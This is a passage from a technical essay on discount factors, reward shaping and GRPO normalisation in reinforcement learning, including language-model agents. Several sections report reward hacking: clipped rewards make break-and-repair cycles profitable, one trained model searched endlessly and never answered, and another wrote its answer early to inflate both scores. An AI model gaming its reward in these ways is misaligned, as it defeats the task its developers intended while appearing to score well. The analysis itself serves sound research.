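| 1 | 13 | 14 | Second |

Any discount factor above the threshold of 0.8 leads to the path with the higher raw score. But moving γ closer to 1 doesn't always help, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would lower the raw score by one point.

The general proof works the same way. For a fixed policy, the return from each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, there are finitely many values of γ at which any two of them can swap ranks. The largest of these values is below 1, and no ranking can change above it. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out, the range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many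 segments, each with its own optimal policy; the example has three.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if episodes have a maximum length, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest undiscounted return. The paper also notes that for any finite collection of such tasks, any discount factor above the largest of their thresholds is high enough for all of them. In tasks that never end, the undiscounted sum may be infinite, and Blackwell-optimal policies instead have the highest average reward per step.

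A policy can have the highest undiscounted return without being Blackwell-optimal. Badia and colleagues used a room of 15×15 squares in which picking up a coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. Any route that reaches the coin within the 200-step limit scores 1, but with any γ between 0 and 1, only the shortest routes are optimal. Discounting here only breaks ties between routes with the same score, so it doesn't reduce the points the agent earns.

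### Why nobody knows the threshold for an Atari game

The threshold depends on details that a developer can't see on the screen. If an agent can take 100 points now or 101 on the next step, the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.990. With 10,000 and 10,001 points, it is about 0.9999. Longer delays also raise the threshold. If the choice is between 1 point now and 10 points after 1,000 decisions, it is about 0.998, and after 10,000 decisions it is about 0.9998.

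*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for tasks with whole-number rewards. Using them requires the number of states, the size of the largest reward and a common denominator for all the transition probabilities. Without such information, no bound below 1 can cover every task, as the example with 10,000 and 10,001 points suggests.

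Even with this information, the bounds can be too close to 1 to be useful. Allamigeon and colleagues cite tasks with n states in which 1/(1 − threshold) is of the order of 2^(n/3). With 60 states, that is about a million, so γ would have to be around 0.999999. These are worst cases, and an Atari game may have a much lower threshold. But the console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to 2^1,024 states, so a worst-case bound isn't useful for a particular game.

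Learning also becomes harder as γ rises. For some algorithms that learn without knowing the transition probabilities, the amount of work grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), according to Allamigeon and colleagues. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 then multiplies the work by about 1,000. If a developer sets γ safely above the threshold, the objective might have the right optimal policy but the agent might be unable to find it.

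### When a lower γ gives a higher score

If the agent has little data, a lower discount factor can lead to a better policy, even when the policy is judged by its undiscounted score. Suppose an agent can take 10 points now or walk 100 steps for 20 points. It has taken 50 steps on similar ground without an accident, so its model treats the ground as safe. In fact, each step ends the game with probability 0.01, and the agent had about a 60% chance of getting through those 50 steps anyway.

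Without discounting, the agent values the walk at 20 points and sets off. But each step carries a 1% chance of disaster that its model leaves out, so it survives all 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and scores 7.3 points on average. With γ = 0.99, it values the walk at 7.3 points and takes the 10 points instead. Discounting by 1% per step has the same effect as assuming a 1% chance of disaster at each step.

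An agent with an accurate model doesn't need this protection. If the prize at the end of the walk is 40 points, the walk is worth 14.6 points on average and the agent should go. If the agent also discounts with γ = 0.99, it counts the danger twice and values the walk at only 5.4 points, so it stays and averages 4.6 points fewer than it would by going.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) give a general explanation in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* of why planning with a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation can give a better result. They compare a long horizon to an overly flexible statistical model, which fits the noise in a small sample. At γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, so errors in the estimated transition probabilities can't affect the choice of policy. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities,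 and errors in the estimates can lead the agent to the wrong one.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for several learning algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the loss, a common way to prevent overfitting. How much lowering γ helps depends on the data, including how much there is and how well it covers the task.

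Hessel and colleagues' nine-state chain is a small example of the same trade-off, since their agents did best with discount factors well below 1. Pohlen and colleagues instead used a discount factor close to 1. They cite Jiang and colleagues' argument that a higher discount factor makes the learning problem more complex, so they also tested a larger network. It reached the average human level in one more game than the standard network.

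In *Skiing*, by contrast, a lower discount factor γ reduces the penalty for missing a gate to almost nothing. More data can correct a poor model, but it can't restore the weight of that penalty. The only reliable way to set γ is to try several values and compare the raw scores.

### Rewards inferred under the wrong γ

The discount factor also matters when a program infers the reward function from someone's behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a person playing the submarine game discounts with γ = 0.5. They surface for 30 points, because the wreck's 100 points are worth only 12.5 to them at the start. A program that assumes γ = 0.9 will infer from this choice that the wreck is worth at most 30/0.729, or about 41 points. An agent trained on the inferred reward with γ = 0.9 will surface too, although diving is the best policy under the true reward with the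 same discount factor.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every model of behaviour in which potential-based shaping of the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, including the model that assumes people act optimally. If the program assumes the wrong discount factor and actions affect what happens next, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

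A program can also assume the correct discount factor and still learn a reward that leads to the wrong behaviour under a different one. Suppose a person can finish a task for 10 points or wait and get 0 points per step. Shaping with a potential of −20 before the finish and γ = 0.9 changes these rewards to 30 for finishing and 2 for each step of waiting. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever returns 20, so finishing is still better by 10 points, and the program can't tell from optimal behaviour which reward is the true one. But if a developer trains an agent on the shaped reward with γ = 0.99, waiting forever returns 200, which is more than the 30 for finishing, so the agent never finishes.

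Skalse and Abate find the strength of this result surprising, because developers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value led to a given policy. They expect similar policies when the two discount factors are close, as they do when two environments are nearly identical.

They add that the problem may disappear if only a single transition has a nonzero reward, since the discount factor then no longer affects which policies are optimal. That is true if the outcome of every move is certain, but not in general. Suppose the only reward comes from leaving one particular room. A safe route reaches the room in ten moves, and a shortcut reaches it in one move with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the game. The safe route is better only if γ⁹ > 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.926.

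People may not have a single discount factor. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, meaning that a reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Someone who divides a reward's value by 1 plus the delay in days prefers 10 points today to 15 tomorrow (10 against 7.5), but prefers 15 points in eleven days to 10 in ten days (1.25 against 0.91). The first choice implies a daily γ below 2/3 and the second a daily γ above 2/3, so no constant discount factor fits both choices.

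## Clipped and normalised rewards in language-model agents

Large language models can also act as agents. In a simulated online shop, for example, a model can search, open product pages, choose options and buy something, issuing one command per turn. The reward usually comes only at the end and depends on whether the model bought the right product. A failed attempt gets no reward, even if most of its turns were sensible.

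Developers add a reward for each turn to give the model more to learn from. Several methods from 2026 compute this reward from changes in a potential, and their papers cite the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The methods then clip, discard or rescale some of the changes, and the theorem covers none of these steps.

### A checklist with clipped changes

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into requirements, some of which depend on others. In the shop, the right size counts only if the product is the right type, while the price is a separate requirement. After each attempt, a second language model records the turns at which the agent met, broke or repaired a requirement.

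Their method, DARS, turns these notes into a potential Φ, which is the average of the following values over all requirements:

- 1 if the agent has met the requirement and nothing it depends on is broken
- e^(−d) if the agent has met it but the nearest broken requirement it depends on is d links away (0.37 for one link, 0.14 for two)
- 0 if the agent has not met it or has broken it

The reward for a turn is the change in Φ, usually clipped to between −0.3 and +0.3. Chen and colleagues clip it to keep turn rewards on a similar scale to the final reward.

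Without clipping, the changes in Φ would sum to its final value, so an agent could gain nothing by breaking a requirement and repairing it. Clipping makes such a gain possible. Suppose an agent has met three requirements, each depending on the one before. It then breaks the first, repairs it, and shows that it is met again one turn later.

| Turn | Φ afterwards | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
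| Breaks the first requirement | 0.168 | −0.832 | −0.3 |
| Repairs it | 0.667 | +0.499 | +0.3 |
| Meets it again | 1 | +0.333 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The agent is back where it started but has earned 0.3. Clipping reduced the loss by 0.532 but the gains by only 0.232, because the loss came in one turn and the gains were spread over two. If the agent had repaired the requirement and met it again in a single turn, the total would have been 0.

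The same thing could happen in the shop. In one recorded attempt to buy a cable, the agent met six of eight requirements by opening the product page and the other two by choosing the size and colour. Suppose it had then gone back to the search page, where it would meet only the requirements for product type and price. Clipping would reduce the penalty for leaving from 0.75 to 0.3, and the reward for reopening the page from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent would still receive the full 0.125 each for choosing the size and colour again, so it would gain 0.25 in total from the detour.

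Chen and colleagues point out the three-requirement cycle themselves and do not claim that their clipped reward preserves the optimal policy.

### Did the agents exploit it?

Clipping changed the reward on 0.4% to 5.2% of turns in the recorded attempts, depending on the task. Chen and colleagues then looked for cycles of breaking and repairing in three training runs on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In these runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters made 57,600 attempts. They defined the excess for each attempt as the clipped total minus the unclipped total.

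A cycle occurred in 1.2–1.5% of attempts. Positive excess made up 1.1–1.4% of all positive rewards. The average excess was between −0.003 and −0.004, which is negative because clipping also reduces sudden gains. In the cable purchase, for example, the three clipped rewards add up to 0.55, although Φ rose from 0 to 1.

A negative average shows that clipping did not inflate rewards overall, but the agent can still gain by repeating the cycle. An agent learns by comparing actions, and a cycle that yields a reward of 0.3 is better than doing nothing for the same number of turns, even if clipping lowers the rewards for other actions.

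The trend during training is more relevant, because an agent learning to exploit the cycle should use it more often over time. Cycles appeared in 0.6–0.7% of all attempts in the first 25 training steps, peaked at 1.6–2.3%, and ended at 1.0–1.6%. Chen and colleagues see no upward trend. However, they only looked for cycles in failed attempts, and failures became rarer as the model improved, so cycles must have become more common among failed attempts. This may only mean that the remaining failures were on harder tasks, where the agent made and corrected more mistakes, but it makes the overall figures less reassuring.

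The counts also depend on the second language model's notes. When it reviewed 1,000 failed attempts twice, only 54–65% of the repairs it noted in one review also appeared in the other. The measurements also cover only a small model on household tasks. Such a cycle needs turns with a negative reward, and when Chen and colleagues trained a larger model on both the shop and ALFWorld, those turns were about ten times as common in the shop.

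An earlier ALFWorld experiment rewarded increases in a simpler potential without penalising decreases, like the reward that made the bicycle ride in circles. Between the first and second halves of training, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%.

Clipping can also reduce performance when there are no cycles. In WebShop, the simulated shop, the small model bought the right product in 63.0% of tasks with clipping and 67.7% without it. GiGPO, the underlying algorithm without the added rewards, reached 65.9%. A likely reason for the drop is that clipping gives the same reward, 0.3, to a page meeting three of eight requirements and a page meeting six, just as it gives 1 for both a ghost and a pellet in *Ms. Pac-Man*. A second run with clipping scored 63.2%, so the low result was probably not due to chance, but Chen and colleagues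 trained only one model with this unclipped setting.

On ALFWorld, by contrast, the clipped version of DARS reached 96.9% with the small model, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO, again with one training run each. A reward that isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy can therefore still improve performance considerably.

### Keeping the potential at the end

Removing the clipping would not be enough to preserve the optimal policy. The unclipped rewards add up to the final value of Φ, which depends on what the agent did, whereas Grześ's rule requires that value to be 0. DARS departs from this rule so that failed attempts get some credit for partial progress. It also leaves γ out of the shaping term, although the agent discounts its rewards with γ = 0.95.

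The leftover potential caused a clear failure in a test where the model had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. If a question requires two searches, the requirements are the two facts and the answer. An agent that finds both facts has a potential of 2/3 and keeps it even if it never answers.

With only this reward added, the trained model eventually made three searches for every validation question and answered none of them, so its accuracy was 0%. The reward for correct answers remained, but GiGPO compares attempts at the same question. Once every attempt fails, they all get the same final reward, so comparing them does not train the model to start answering.

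Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for a supported answer and penalties for an unsupported answer or no answer. The full method then scored 41.6% on new questions, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO. With only the bonus and penalties, the model stopped searching and scored 24.6%.

In another experiment, they continued training models that had already learned to shop. They made the added rewards cancel by correcting the last turn's reward so that the discounted total equalled the original return, which is the same idea as PBIM's final deduction. The larger model bought the right product in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 86.8% after equally long training with GiGPO. The small model did no better than with GiGPO. These runs also used a different annotator and started from trained models, so they can't show how much the correction itself contributed.

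### Three other uses of the shaping theorem

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. They measure whether the code helped by prompting the model for an answer just before the code runs and again after the model has considered the result. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The reward for using the code is the second score minus the first, so it is 2 when a wrong answer becomes correct and −2 when a correct answer becomes wrong.

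TACO relies on the shaping theorem more than the other methods do. Feng and colleagues state the theorem as a proposition and use it to justify TACO's added reward, though they call this a soundness argument and not a guarantee for the whole training procedure. The proposition requires a final potential of 0, but TACO's final potential is the score of the second answer, and no later step subtracts it.

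The starting potential is also a problem because in the theorem it belongs to a state the agent can't influence, but in TACO it depends on the reasoning the model has already done. A model that works out the correct answer before running any code earns 0 for the code. If it delays that reasoning until after the code runs, and would have answered wrongly before then, it earns 2 for the same final answer.

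TACO also normalises these rewards across several attempts, then sets the result to 0 for any attempt in which the code spoiled a correct answer. Suppose the rewards in four attempts are 2, 2, 0 and −2. After normalisation, the harmless third attempt scores −0.30, while TACO changes the fourth attempt's score from −1.51 to 0. The difference in potential therefore no longer penalises the fourth attempt. A separate reward for the final answer still does, so the model doesn't necessarily learn to prefer misleading code.

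Even so, taking the difference seems to help. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead, the model learned to write its answer early, which raised both scores. It averaged 67.5% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the full method.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the potentials in *PGPO* as a training signal and say that it lacks the policy invariance of reward shaping. The potential of a state is the average return of all attempts that passed through it. If opening a cabinet takes the agent from a state with a potential of 0.5 to one with 0.75, the action gets a score of 0.25 before normalisation, even if the attempt later fails.

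The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but here the potential changes with every new batch of attempts. Zheng and colleagues also divide the differences by their standard deviation among attempts in the same state, so the scaled differences no longer cancel along a trajectory.

They don't need to cancel if the potentials are accurate, because the difference between the value of the next state and the value of the current one is then a reasonable estimate of how good the action was, much like the error an actor-critic agent learns from. PGPO's weakness is that it treats two situations as the same state whenever the agent receives the same text. An agent carrying a heated mug and one with empty hands may both read that they have arrived at a closed cabinet, although only the first is close to finishing its task.

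The third method trains models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) give every step of a valid proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05, and the step with the error and all later steps score −0.1.

Kim and Yun interpret these scores using a potential, the probability that the model will turn the proof so far into a valid one. This probability would rise as the model completed sound steps and drop to 0 at the first error. They present this as an interpretation and do not claim a formal guarantee.

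The actual scores aren't differences in this potential. Sound steps in a failed proof should earn at least 0, but they score −0.05. In valid proofs, the scores add up to the number of steps, whereas differences in potential would add up to the same total for every valid proof of a theorem.

The shaping theorem also concerns returns, while Kim and Yun credit each step only with its own score and the result of the whole proof. When they used returns instead, their method was closer to the theorem's setting, but the results did not improve. The model proved 55.3% of the theorems in one benchmark within 32 attempts each, compared with 57.1% for their own method and 55.7% with no scores for individual steps.

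### Dividing by the standard deviation of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm on which these methods build, changes the rewards again. For each prompt, the model writes several answers. GRPO subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and a fraction p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)).

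| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Differences multiplied by | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 0.242 | 4.13 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 in 16 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 in 16 | 0.242 | 4.13 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Normalising rewards within a group is a positive affine transformation, so the answers to a prompt keep their order. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its original version, dividing the rewards changes the relative weight of that penalty, as scaling does with an entropy reward.

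All prompts share one network, however, so an update that helps with one may hurt another. Suppose the model answers prompt A correctly half the time and prompt B 15 times out of 16. A small change to the network would raise the success rate on A by 1 percentage point and lower the rate on B by 0.6 points. The average success rate over the two prompts would rise by 0.2 points, so the change is worth making.

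With the division, the gain on A counts as 1 × 2 = 2 and the loss on B as 0.6 × 4.13 = 2.48. The loss is now larger, so GRPO moves the network in the opposite direction, making it better at B and worse at A. This lowers the average success rate.

With large groups, each GRPO update without the division follows the slope of the sum of the success rates. The division multiplies the slope for each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximises the sum of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts. This function increases with p, so a network that does as well as possible on every prompt is optimal with or without the division. If no network can do that, the two objectives may favour different compromises.

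The best answer to a single prompt can also change if rewards have more than two values and depend on chance. With two answers per group, the one with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference between their rewards. Suppose one plan always earns 35 points and another earns 99 points with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. The second plan averages 44.6 points but scores lower than the first 55% of the time, so training favours the first. Larger groups reduce this effect. It doesn't occur when rewards are only 0 or 1, because the plan that succeeds more often also wins more comparisons.

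*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation for giving extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but skips this division. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of each answer, so comparing it with ordinary GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

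GiGPO's published results, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, provide a more direct comparison. With the division, the success rate for both the smaller and larger models was 0.6 percentage points higher on ALFWorld and 2.4 points lower on WebShop. All four differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties, so these results don't show whether the division helps or hurts.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes more sense when rewards differ in scale between tasks, which is the problem Pop-Art solves for Atari games. If every task gives a reward of 0 or 1, the scales already match, and the division only changes how much weight each prompt gets.
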